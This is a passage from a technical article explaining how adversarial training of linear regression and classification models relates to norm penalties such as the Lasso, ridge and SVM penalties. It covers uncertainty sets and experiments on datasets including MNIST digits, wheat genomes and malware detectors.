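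Outside these conditions, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the match still holds approximately if there are many data points and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, because Xᵀs/m should then average out to nearly zero. They treat the signs of the residuals as unrelated to the inputs, which is doubtful when the weights have been shrunk a lot, since the residuals then still contain part of the signal. Normally distributed data give a better reason to expect a match, because the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is always √(2/π), about 0.80, times its root mean square. The adversarial objective then depends on β only through the root-mean-square error and ‖β‖_*, and it increases with both, so its minimiser must lie on the penalty path. The ten-point example departs from the path because one residual is much larger than the others, which makes the ratio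 of mean absolute error to root-mean-square error change sharply with β.

The standard demonstration uses the Diabetes dataset, which records ten variables for 442 patients: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The target measures disease progression a year later. When Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the ten coefficients against ‖β‖₁, the curves for the Lasso and for adversarial training in the maximum norm were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set coefficients to exactly zero. The condition on the size of the predictions held for only part of the path, but the curves stayed very close over the rest.

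Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, computed the solution under Euclidean attacks at 200 radii. The coefficient curves resembled those of ridge regression except at large radii. All the coefficients collapsed to zero at a radius of about 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, whereas the ridge coefficients only decayed slowly as λ increased.

### Exact fits and all-zero weights

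The collapse happens at a radius that is easy to calculate. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all-zero weights are optimal if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attack. Consider the earlier regression with targets (3, 4) and a single input of (0.5, −0.2). Here Xᵀy is 0.7 and ‖y‖₁ is 7, so the weight is zero from a radius of 0.1 upwards. With a total budget of 0.1, the same data gave a weight of 0.72, and the weight reached zero only at 0.14. The per-sample opponent is stronger at the same radius because changing both points by 0.1 adds up to a disturbance of length 0.141.

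Adversarial training also differs from ridge regression at small radii. A model with more weights than data points can usually fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways. Every residual is then zero, and the adversarial objective reduces to ε²‖β‖_*². The best exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Adversarial training reaches this solution at some positive radius and stays there for every smaller positive radius, whereas ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm as λ goes to zero but doesn't reach it at any positive λ.

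To find the threshold, consider allowing a small error t at data point i. This raises the objective directly, by about 2tε‖β‖_*/m. It also permits smaller weights. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the minimum norm changes with the target yᵢ, so that the error lets the norm fall by |αᵢ|t. That lowers the objective by about 2ε²‖β‖_*|αᵢ|t. The error is worth allowing only if ε|αᵢ| exceeds 1/m. The exact fit is therefore optimal as long as

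ε ≤ 1 / (m × the largest |αᵢ|)

Ribeiro and colleagues give this threshold in Theorem 1 and prove that it is exact when the rows of X are linearly independent. The numbers αᵢ are the entries of a vector α that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

For example, take two data points with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with a target of 1, and Euclidean attacks. The weights (1, 0.5) fit exactly and have a norm of 1.118. The solution of the second problem is α = (0.894, 0.224), so the exact fit remains optimal up to a radius of 1/(2 × 0.894) ≈ 0.56. At radii of √5/2 ≈ 1.12 and above, the optimal weights are all zero. Between these two radii, the optimal weights shrink and leave some training error.

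With one data point nothing lies between the thresholds. Let the target be 1 and let the input have length 1, so that only the coefficient β along the input matters. Adversarial training minimises (|1 − β| + ε|β|)², and for β between 0 and 1 the expression inside the brackets is 1 − (1 − ε)β. If ε is below 1, this decreases with β and the best coefficient is 1. If ε is above 1, it increases and the best coefficient is 0. At exactly ε = 1, every coefficient from 0 to 1 is equally good. Ridge regression minimises (1 − β)² + λβ², which gives 1/(1 + λ):

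| Radius ε or strength λ | Adversarial training | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

Ridge regression does not have this jump, but some other penalised problems do. With a single data point, the per-sample and total budgets are the same, and the penalised problem with an unsquared loss, |1 − β| + ε|β|, jumps at the same place. The jump comes from the absolute value, whose slope does not shrink as the error approaches zero, so a weak penalty cannot move the solution away from an exact fit. Squared error is flat at zero, so any penalty moves the solution.

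Ribeiro and colleagues also found this transition in a larger dataset of simulated normal data, with 60 points and 200 inputs. The training error of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted radius, while the errors of ridge regression and the Lasso fell gradually. With the number of points fixed at 60, this threshold radius rose as they added inputs.

A higher threshold suggests that the interpolator withstands larger attacks, including on new data, within limits. Ribeiro and colleagues show that an attack of radius ε raises the root-mean-square error on test points by at most ε‖β‖_*. In their simulations, adding inputs made the minimum-norm interpolator more robust when the norm it minimised was the dual of the attack's norm. When the norms do not match in this way, adding inputs can make the interpolator less robust. For example, if the interpolator minimises the Euclidean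 norm but attacks are measured in the maximum norm, the bound depends on ‖β‖₁, which can be as large as √d times the Euclidean norm for d inputs, or 100 times for 10,000 inputs. A small norm is therefore evidence of robustness only against attacks measured in its dual norm.

### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

The middle term also has a practical advantage. A good penalty strength for the Lasso depends on the noise level of the targets, which the analyst usually does not know. In adversarial training, the middle term multiplies ‖β‖_* by the mean absolute residual, so the penalty becomes stronger when the targets are noisier.

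Ribeiro and colleagues make this precise for attacks in the maximum norm. Suppose that the targets are y = Xβ° + e, where β° is the vector of true weights and e is the noise. For the Lasso, the standard guarantee on prediction error requires

λ > 3 × (largest absolute entry of Xᵀe) / m

If the noise doubles, the required λ doubles. For adversarial training the requirement is

ε > 3 × (largest absolute entry of Xᵀe) / ‖e‖₁

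Doubling the noise now doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. The average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs is then at most 8ε‖β°‖₁ × (mean of |e| + 10ε‖β°‖₁). For independent normal noise, a suitable radius is proportional to M√(log d / m), where M is the largest absolute entry of X. The corresponding λ for the Lasso has an extra factor of σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

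The square-root Lasso also doesn't require knowing the noise level, because its penalty adjusts to the noise through the root-mean-square residual. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang proposed it in 2011 for this reason. Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that it is equivalent to the robust problem with a separate limit on each column. The two methods that don't require the noise level are therefore both robust regressions with the same loss, and they differ only in whether the opponent's limits apply to the columns or the rows of the data.

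The guarantee does not extend to exact fits in large samples. An interpolator reproduces the noise in the training targets, so its predictions at the training points differ from the noiseless values by exactly that noise, however much data there is. The guarantee's bound on this error, however, shrinks as m grows. For normal noise and enough data, the radius that the guarantee requires must therefore lie above the interpolation threshold.

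This radius also doesn't measure the attacks a user should expect. It falls roughly by half when the amount of data quadruples, but there is no reason to expect an attacker's budget to shrink in the same way. Even when Ribeiro and colleagues tested their models under attack, the training radius that gave the lowest error was not always the radius of the attack.

They tried the method on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, using the genome to predict a continuous trait. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same data in their 2022 paper, with 252 lines for training, 252 for testing, and 1,000 to 16,000 randomly chosen genome positions as inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the Lasso and adversarial training in the maximum norm, each at its best setting, predicted much better than the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. As the number of inputs grew, the three became about equally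 accurate. At 16,000 inputs, the training error of adversarial training again dropped abruptly to zero, while those of the Lasso and ridge regression declined slowly.

To set the radius that needs no noise estimate, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise e with simulated normal noise. They found the theorem's factor of 3 too large and used 0.5 instead. They chose this value by experiment, so the method still involved some tuning. Its test error was comparable to that of a Lasso whose λ was chosen by five-fold *cross-validation*, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests each candidate λ on the rest.

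Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison on the wheat data with a default radius. Adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in the trait (interquartile range 27% to 46% over resampled data), and the cross-validated Lasso explained 38% (27% to 41%). The ranges overlap heavily, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either method for accuracy.

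Computation had been the main practical obstacle. A general-purpose convex solver did not converge on the wheat problem within a day, whereas the solver that Ribeiro and colleagues designed in 2024 took less than five minutes. It solves a sequence of ridge regressions and adjusts their weightings after each one. Because the weightings change with the residuals, they can account for the term that no fixed penalty reproduces.

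## Is a penalised linear classifier a robust one?

The opponent can always make a regression error larger, but pushing a point towards a classifier's boundary may not increase the loss if the point is far enough on the correct side. Whether a norm penalty matches a robust problem in classification therefore depends on where the points lie.

The standard example of a penalised linear classifier is the *support vector machine* (SVM), which minimises the total *hinge loss* plus a norm penalty. The hinge loss of a data point is max(1 − margin, 0), where the margin is the label y (+1 or −1) times the score w·x + b. A positive margin means the point is classified correctly. The loss is zero for margins of 1 or more, and below 1 it rises by as much as the margin falls. Textbooks usually square the norm in the penalty, as in ridge regression.

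### One budget for the whole training set

The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns data that no line (or plane, in higher dimensions) separates into the two classes. The opponent has a total budget: it may move each training point xᵢ by some δᵢ, as long as the norms of all the moves add up to at most ε. Then

min over w, b of [ max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b), 0) ] = min over w, b of [ Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0) + ε‖w‖_* ]

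If the Euclidean norm measures the moves, the right side is the standard SVM. Other norms give other versions of the SVM. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) matches moves measured by the maximum norm with the 1-norm SVM, which penalises the sum of absolute weights.

As in regression, the proof finds an upper bound and then a disturbance that reaches it. Moving point i by δᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖_*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. Summing over all the points shows that the opponent can raise the total loss by at most ε‖w‖_*. This upper bound holds for any data.

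To reach the bound, the opponent needs a point whose loss rises by the full amount. If the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves at least one point on the wrong side of the boundary or on it. The margin of that point is zero or less, so its loss is on the sloping part of the hinge. The opponent uses the whole budget on this point, and its loss rises by exactly ε‖w‖_*.

The second half also works for a correctly classified point whose margin is at most 1. The two objectives therefore differ only when the weights are so large that every margin exceeds 1, which is possible only for separable data. In that case the robust problem can have many solutions, because any boundary more than ε from every point has zero worst-case loss once the weights are large enough. The penalised problem still distinguishes between these boundaries, and with a weak enough penalty its solution is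 the one whose nearest point is farthest away.

The worst case involves a single point, so the penalty is the same whether the opponent may divide the budget among points or must use it all on one. Xu and colleagues show that every uncertainty set between these two extremes also gives this penalty. If the opponent divides the budget equally among m points, each can move by only ε/m. For an SVM with 1,000 training points, a penalty strength of 1 therefore covers simultaneous moves of only 0.001 per point.

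Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to choose the penalty strength. The penalty is proportional to the total disturbance ε, so if an analyst has a probability distribution for ε, minimising the average worst case over that distribution gives an ordinary SVM whose penalty strength is the expected value of ε. They also suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other to estimate the size and direction of the disturbance. This probably overestimates measurement noise, because the two halves contain different examples.

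### A budget for every point

Adversarial training gives each point its own budget of ε. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derive the resulting objective for the SVM without its penalty:

Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖_*, 0)

The norm of the weights is now inside each point's loss. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens for every convex loss that never increases with the margin, because the attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖_*. In regression with absolute errors, a per-sample budget still produced an exact penalty, mε‖β‖_*, because every error grew by the same amount. The hinge loss doesn't reduce to an exact penalty in this way, because its flat part can keep the losses of points with large margins from growing by the full amount.

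Take weights of (2, −1) and a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. The dual norm of the weights is 3, so an attack can lower a margin by up to 0.3. Suppose three points have margins of 2.0, 1.1 and −0.5.

| | Margin 2.0 | Margin 1.1 | Margin −0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss without an attack | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total budget of 0.1, spent on the third point | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Budget of 0.1 for every point | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
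| Hinge loss plus 0.3 for every point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The second row equals the hinge loss plus a penalty of 0.1 × 3, as the theorem requires. The last row triples this penalty because there are three points. A penalty this large is needed to guarantee that it covers a per-sample attack for every choice of weights. It overestimates the damage here because the first point can absorb its whole perturbation without loss and the second can absorb part of its own.

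In general, the per-sample attack increases the total loss by at least ε‖w‖_* times the number of points with a margin of 1 or less, and by at most ε‖w‖_* times the number with a margin below 1 + ε‖w‖_*. In the example these counts are one and two, so the increase must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and it is 0.5. The strength of the matching penalty changes as training moves points across these thresholds.

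If three points have margins of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, the per-sample attack lowers the margins to 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1, and the loss stays at zero. The SVM penalty still adds 0.3, and the version scaled for three points adds 0.9. Even the total-budget equivalence fails at these weights, because the weights classify every point correctly with a margin above 1.

Papers do not always distinguish between the two budgets. Bertsimas and colleagues call their result equivalent to Xu and colleagues' theorem, although the uncertainty sets are different. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) cites the equivalence and then replaces the SVM penalty with a separate uncertainty set for each data point, which is not the set in the theorem.

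The choice between them also affects accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue that per-sample sets are overly conservative because they allow all the points to move in the worst direction at once. They cite earlier experiments in which penalised classifiers often did better under random noise. *Robust Classification* reports results that favour per-sample sets. On most of 75 public datasets, its per-sample SVM was more accurate on new data than an SVM with no penalty. It also beat the penalised SVM, by 2.1% on average, in the cases selected by a rule that the researchers had derived from experiments. The two sets of results are compatible, because Bertsimas and colleagues recommend choosing the radius by validation, and a small enough radius is not conservative. But they measured accuracy on ordinary test data, so the comparison does not show which classifier better withstands attacks.

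### The comparison on handwritten digits

The contrast between a penalty inside the loss and one outside it goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They studied *logistic regression*, a linear classifier whose loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Under a maximum-norm attack of radius ε, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−margin + ε‖w‖₁))

This resembles an L1 penalty, the Lasso's λ‖w‖₁, but the norm is inside the logarithm, so its effect can fade as the model grows more confident. For small ε‖w‖₁, a point's loss increases by approximately ε‖w‖₁ times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. That probability is about 5% at a margin of 3 and about 95% at a margin of −3. An L1 penalty has the same strength in both cases, so Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as "more 'worst case'" than adversarial training. They add that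 the fading is not guaranteed, because adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that fits its data poorly.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested an ordinary logistic regression on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier got 1.6% of the test images wrong, and 99% when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

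"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not report how an L1 penalty would have affected its linear classifier. It tested the penalty on maxout networks, a type of neural network, trained on all ten digits. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 worked well on these networks. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but didn't improve generalisation. The coefficient and the radius are not on the same scale, even though one is a hundred times smaller, because the penalty adds up the weights of hundreds of units and no single perturbation can have its maximum effect on all of them at once. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about linear classifiers.

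Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made the missing comparison in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They trained logistic regression on the same 3s and 7s and attacked it with the same radius of 0.25. An L2 penalty penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights.

| Training method | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, from Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
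| L2 penalty, strength 0.05, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

An L1 penalty of strength 32 reduced the error under attack to 25%, slightly lower than adversarial training did. So a penalty can make a linear classifier far more robust than ordinary training does, though it lowers accuracy on clean images by a few percentage points. The penalty needs to be much stronger than those Goodfellow and colleagues tried.

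Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder of the two methods, partly because adversarial training completely failed at a radius of 0.5. This is a weak argument, since an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell a 3 from a 7. Their other evidence is better. Setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1 defeated both the adversarially trained model, for which around 20 pixels were enough, and a model with a strong L1 penalty. The model with the L2 penalty was reasonably robust to both this attack and the original one.

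### Shrinking the weights leaves the boundary in place

Small weights in themselves cannot explain why these penalties work. If we multiply w and b by the same positive number, every score keeps its sign, so every decision stays the same. The distance from a point to the boundary also stays the same, because it is the point's margin divided by ‖w‖_*, and both are multiplied by that number.

Halving the weights in the earlier example gives (1, −0.5), with a dual norm of 1.5. If b halves as well, the margins become 1.0, 0.55 and −0.25. The distances are still 0.67, 0.37 and −0.17, where the minus sign marks the misclassified point. An attacker needs the same budget as before to change each decision, even though the penalty has halved. In regression, by contrast, halving β halves the effect of any disturbance on the prediction.

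A penalty can therefore make a linear classifier more robust only indirectly, by changing the direction of w or the size of b relative to w. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, write the score as the length of w times the signed distance to the boundary, so the length of w scales the distances used in the loss. When w is long, nearly all the correctly classified points have margins above 1, and the loss depends only on how far the misclassified points are from the boundary. Training then turns the boundary to fit the last few difficult points, even if this brings it close to many others. When w is short, every margin is below 1 and every point affects the loss, so a few difficult points have little influence.

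For very strong penalties the direction can be worked out. If all the margins are below 1 and the two classes are equally large, b cancels out and the total hinge loss is

m − (m/2) w·(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. Among weights of a given Euclidean length, this is smallest when w points from one average to the other. An L2 penalty therefore turns the classifier towards a simple rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. Among weights with a given sum of absolute values, the loss is smallest when all the weight is on the one input whose averages differ most. This probably explains the result with the 20 pixels: a strong L1 penalty concentrates the weights on a few pixels, and so does adversarial training with a large maximum-norm radius, because its objective becomes an L1 penalty once all the margins are low.

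Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. Stronger penalties increased both the average distance from the training images to the boundary and the training error. The test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the strongest penalties, some classifiers, such as the one for 1s and 8s, had very high errors on both training and test images. This happens because b has dropped out of the formula above, so the data no longer determine where the boundary lies between the two averages.

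These experiments measure average distance, which is only a rough guide to robust accuracy because a few very distant points can raise the average without making any other point harder to attack.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the robust error of linear classifiers trained with both a per-sample attack and a penalty. They assume normally distributed inputs and let the input dimension and the number of data points grow in proportion. The robust error is the ordinary error plus the share of points that are correctly classified but within ε of the boundary. For a given noise level, the ordinary error depends only on the angle between the classifier's weights w and the true weights. The share of points near the boundary also depends on the ratio of the dual norm of w to its Euclidean norm. Rescaling w changes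 neither the angle nor the ratio.

When data were scarce, an L1 penalty gave a lower robust error than an L2 penalty against maximum-norm attacks, and its advantage grew with ε. When there were as many data points as inputs, the best penalty changed smoothly from L2 to L1 as ε grew.

In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas and colleagues leave out the SVM penalty because, they argue, combining it with a per-sample attack would count robustness twice. But when Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty for the lowest error, the type of penalty still made a difference, so the best strength was not always zero. At least for this kind of data, then, a penalty can improve robustness even when the training already includes the attack.

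### Does robustness explain generalisation?

Xu and colleagues go further and present their theorem as "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The usual explanation is that a penalty limits the classifiers that training can choose from, which makes it harder to fit chance features of the sample. Xu and colleagues instead base their explanation on treating test points as disturbed training points.

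To turn this into a proof, they divide the input space into small cells, so that any two points in the same cell are at most ε apart. They then pair each test point with a training point that has the same label and lies in the same cell, using each point only once. With enough data drawn independently from one distribution, the share of test points left without a partner falls to zero. Each paired test point is a training point moved by at most ε, so its loss exceeds its partner's by at most ε‖w‖₂. The expected error on new data is then at most

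(share of unpaired points) + ε‖w‖₂ + (average hinge loss on the training data)

If ε falls to zero slowly enough as the data grow, this bound leads to *consistency*, meaning that the classifier's error approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve. This step also requires a model flexible enough to approximate any continuous boundary. A linear classifier on the raw inputs is not that flexible, so Xu and colleagues apply the SVM to transformed inputs.

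The proof does not depend on the equivalence. It lets each point be perturbed independently by up to ε. In that setting the penalty is only an upper bound, and the bound holds whether or not the data are separable. The proof also assumes independent samples from a single distribution, an assumption the robust view was supposed to make unnecessary.

The number of cells is a bigger problem. With ten inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, covering the space takes about 280 million cells for each label. The bound in the proof then requires more than about 300 billion training points to guarantee that at most 10% of the test points are unpaired. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space, but the proof does not use this, so it cannot explain why SVMs do well with a few thousand examples.

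The proof follows the outline of an earlier one by Steinwart, which reaches the same conclusion by limiting the complexity of the classifiers and by using stability, the property that the Lasso lacks. Robustness is therefore one of several sufficient explanations.

Consistency also doesn't protect against an attacker with a fixed budget, because it requires ε to shrink as the data grow. Suppose a single input is always 0 in one class and 0.01 in the other. A threshold of 0.005 classifies every new point correctly, but an attacker who can change the input by 0.1 can reverse every decision.

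## What other robust linear problems does the same argument produce?

The proofs for regression and for the SVM used only one fact about the uncertainty set: how far a disturbance from it can move the score. For a set U of possible changes to one input, this distance is

σ(w) = max over δ in U of w·δ

Mathematicians call σ the *support function* of U. If U is a ball of radius ε in some norm, σ(w) is ε‖w‖_*, as before. Other sets give other penalties, and Xu and colleagues present their equivalence as a way to obtain more general versions of the SVM.

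If each training point can move within U, its worst-case hinge loss is

max(1 − y(w·x + b) + σ(−yw), 0)

The direction is −yw because the opponent minimises the margin. The sign makes no difference for a set symmetric about zero, such as a ball.

This training problem is always convex, so any local minimum is global. For a fixed δ, w·δ is linear in w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The hinge loss is convex and nondecreasing in the term inside it, so it preserves convexity, as does adding a convex penalty such as ½‖w‖². The set U need not be convex, since a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it.

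### Boxes and ellipsoids

Suppose that input j can be wrong by up to rⱼ in either direction. The set is then a box, and the opponent pushes every input to the end of its range, so σ(w) is the sum of rⱼ|wⱼ|. With a variable uⱼ standing for |wⱼ| and a variable ξᵢ for the loss at each point, the robust SVM becomes

minimise Σ ξᵢ subject to
- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Σ rⱼuⱼ
- ξᵢ ≥ 0
- −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ

The objective and all the constraints are linear, which makes this a *linear program*, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve.

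Any other bounded polyhedron, written as all δ with Aδ ≤ c, also leads to a linear program. Maximising w·δ over the polyhedron is itself a linear program, and its dual is to minimise c·z over all z ≥ 0 with Aᵀz = w. The two problems have the same optimal value, so replacing the opponent's maximum with the dual minimum leaves a single minimisation over w, b, ξ and z.

One useful polyhedron is the budgeted set, a box in which at most Γ inputs can be wrong by their full amounts rⱼ. Its support function is the sum of the Γ largest values of rⱼ|wⱼ|. In their portfolio example, Bertsimas and colleagues found that a budgeted set gave rather cautious investments. But when they altered every past return at random by up to 2%, the results from the budgeted set hardly changed, while those from an ellipsoid got substantially worse.

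An ellipsoid can represent errors that occur together. If the noise in the inputs has covariance matrix Σ, the natural set contains every δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ γ². Writing δ as γΣ^(1/2)v, with v of length at most 1, gives

σ(w) = γ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂ = γ√(wᵀΣw)

The square root is the standard deviation of the noise in the score, so the robust problem subtracts γ standard deviations from every margin. In the final program, a variable t replaces Σ rⱼuⱼ in the loss constraints, and the constraint γ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂ ≤ t replaces those on uⱼ. Because the new constraint limits a Euclidean length, this is a *second-order cone program*, which is harder to solve than a linear program but still routine. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, credits Bhattacharyya et al. and Shivaswamy et al. with using such programs for classifiers with uncertain data.

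For weights of (2, −1), and errors of typical size 0.1 in the first input and 0.3 in the second, the sets compare as follows:

| Uncertainty set | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|
| Box with limits 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.50 |
| The same box, but only one input can be wrong | 0.30 |
| Ellipsoid with γ = 1, independent errors | 0.36 |
| Ellipsoid with γ = 1, errors with correlation 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Ellipsoid with γ = 1, errors with correlation −0.8 | 0.48 |

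The two weights have opposite signs, so errors that rise together mostly cancel in the score.

Choosing γ so that the ellipsoid contains most of the noise can make γ larger than necessary, because only the noise in the score matters. With 100 inputs and normally distributed noise, the ellipsoid needs a γ of about 11.2 to contain 95% of the noise, but for any fixed w, a γ of 1.64 is enough to cover the drop in the score 95% of the time. If the analyst knows only the mean and covariance of the noise, a γ of 4.36 guarantees the same 95% coverage for any distribution.

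Ginodi combines the worst case with the average. An adversary chooses the covariance of normal noise around each point, within a limit on its total variance, and the classifier minimises the expected hinge loss. The worst choice puts all the variance along w, which gives a smoothed hinge loss. In his experiments, the method did as well as an SVM and in some cases slightly better.

Rescaling the inputs before fitting a model with a Euclidean penalty amounts to choosing an ellipsoid of allowed input errors. Dividing input j by sⱼ multiplies its weight by sⱼ, so the penalty on the new weights equals ε√(Σ sⱼ²wⱼ²) in the old ones. This is the support function of an ellipsoid that extends εsⱼ along input j. People who divide each input by its standard deviation, as is common, are therefore assuming that errors are proportional to spread. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and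 their temperatures one of 0.5 degrees, an ε of 0.1 allows errors of up to 1.5 years and 0.05 degrees. But hospitals usually know a patient's age exactly, and many thermometers have errors larger than 0.05 degrees.

### Matching the penalty to the attacker

An attacker who can change every pixel of an image slightly faces a maximum-norm limit, and the matching penalty is the sum of absolute weights, as in the Lasso. A spammer would rather change a few words completely, which corresponds to a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. The best attack then puts the whole change into the input with the largest absolute weight, so σ(w) is ε times that absolute weight. Penalising the largest absolute weight evens out the weights, so that no single word decides the outcome. The Lasso penalty instead favours classifiers that rely on a few words, which this attacker can easily fool.

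Many security classifiers use inputs that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs in an email. An attacker who can flip K of them lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. This is the largest absolute weight when K = 1, and the sum of all the absolute weights when K equals the number of inputs. The right penalty therefore depends on how many inputs the attacker can flip.

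*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tests the idea on Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests. The data included 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, with 10,000 features. The secure version keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound, which has much the same effect as penalising the largest weight. The simulated attacker knew the classifier's weights and changed the most useful features first.

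With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless apps, the detection rate fell to 60% after two changes for the ordinary SVM and after fifteen for the bounded SVM. The paper describes this as a roughly tenfold improvement, but the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the bounded one. The bounded SVM detected only slightly less unmodified malware than the ordinary one. With enough changes, though, malicious apps have nearly the same features as harmless ones, and no classifier can separate them.

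*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* compares five SVM penalties on spam, with 200 words as inputs, and on malware in PDF files, with 114 keyword counts. Under attacks that changed few features, the SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly, as the theory predicts. However, the rule for choosing each classifier's settings also favoured evenly sized weights and weights of zero, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalties.

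The same paper proposes an "octagonal" penalty, a weighted average of the sum of absolute weights and the largest absolute weight, as a compromise between sparsity and security. In the tests it was reasonably secure and produced many more zero weights. The penalty also has a robust interpretation. As with the elastic net, the penalties for two combined disturbances add up, so it covers small changes everywhere plus a large change somewhere.

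Neither norm describes an attacker who can only add features to a file. Removing keywords from a PDF file may break it, but adding them does no harm. If malware has the label +1 and the additions total at most ε, the score of a malicious file falls by at most ε times the size of the most negative weight. This attacker can't use positive weights to lower the score, yet a penalty on the largest absolute weight shrinks them too. Separate upper and lower bounds on the weights avoid this. After tuning against simulated attacks, the secure Android classifier allowed larger weights on signs of malware than on signs of harmlessness.

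*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers an opponent who deletes K inputs from each data point by setting them to zero. The worst choice is the K inputs with the largest ywⱼxⱼ, which contribute most to the margin. If the inputs are words in an email, deleting a word the email does not contain has no effect, so the penalty depends on the email and no norm of the weights can reproduce it. The duality step for linear programs still applies, because allowing fractional deletions turns the set of possible deletions into a polyhedron without changing the maximum. The paper also keeps the usual ½‖w‖² term, so the final problem is a quadratic program.

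The problem is harder to solve if the opponent must delete the same K inputs from every data point, even though this restriction weakens the opponent. It is still convex, but Globerson and Roweis found no more efficient way to identify the worst deletion than trying every combination of K inputs. With 57 inputs and K = 10, there are about 43 billion combinations.

Globerson and Roweis trained their per-point version on only 50 emails at a time and compared it with a linear SVM. On Spambase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, it made fewer errors even with no terms deleted. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, it did better with up to 20 of the 185 terms deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. In a similar test on handwritten digits, they deleted pixels at random. Random deletions resemble a failing camera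 more than an opponent's attack, and they call for less protection. With 50 pixels missing, raising K improved accuracy at telling 4s from 7s only up to K = 25.

The strength of the penalty matters as well as its shape. The Lasso has the right norm for maximum-norm attacks, but cross-validation chooses the penalty's strength for clean data. When Ribeiro and colleagues attacked regression models with a radius of 0.2, adversarial training beat the Lasso on all seven datasets. On the diabetes data it explained 20% of the variance, against 4% for the Lasso. On the abalone data it explained 18%, while the Lasso did worse than always predicting the average.

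### Structured outputs and matrices

In *structured prediction*, the output has many interdependent parts, such as the grammatical tags of the words in a sentence. A linear model gives each candidate output a score w·φ(x, y), where the vector φ(x, y) describes the input x and output y together. A structural SVM trains the weights so that the correct output outscores every wrong one by a margin.

Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, let the opponent disturb these feature vectors. An ellipsoidal set of disturbances again adds a dual-norm penalty to the ordinary training problem. A polyhedral set adds a penalty that is linear in a transformed set of weights, much as c·z above is linear in z. In their experiments, the robust models outperformed ordinary structural SVMs when the test data had drifted from the training data. The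 sets are probably larger than they need to be, because changing one word alters many entries of φ together, so few of the disturbances in an ellipsoid correspond to any real sentence.

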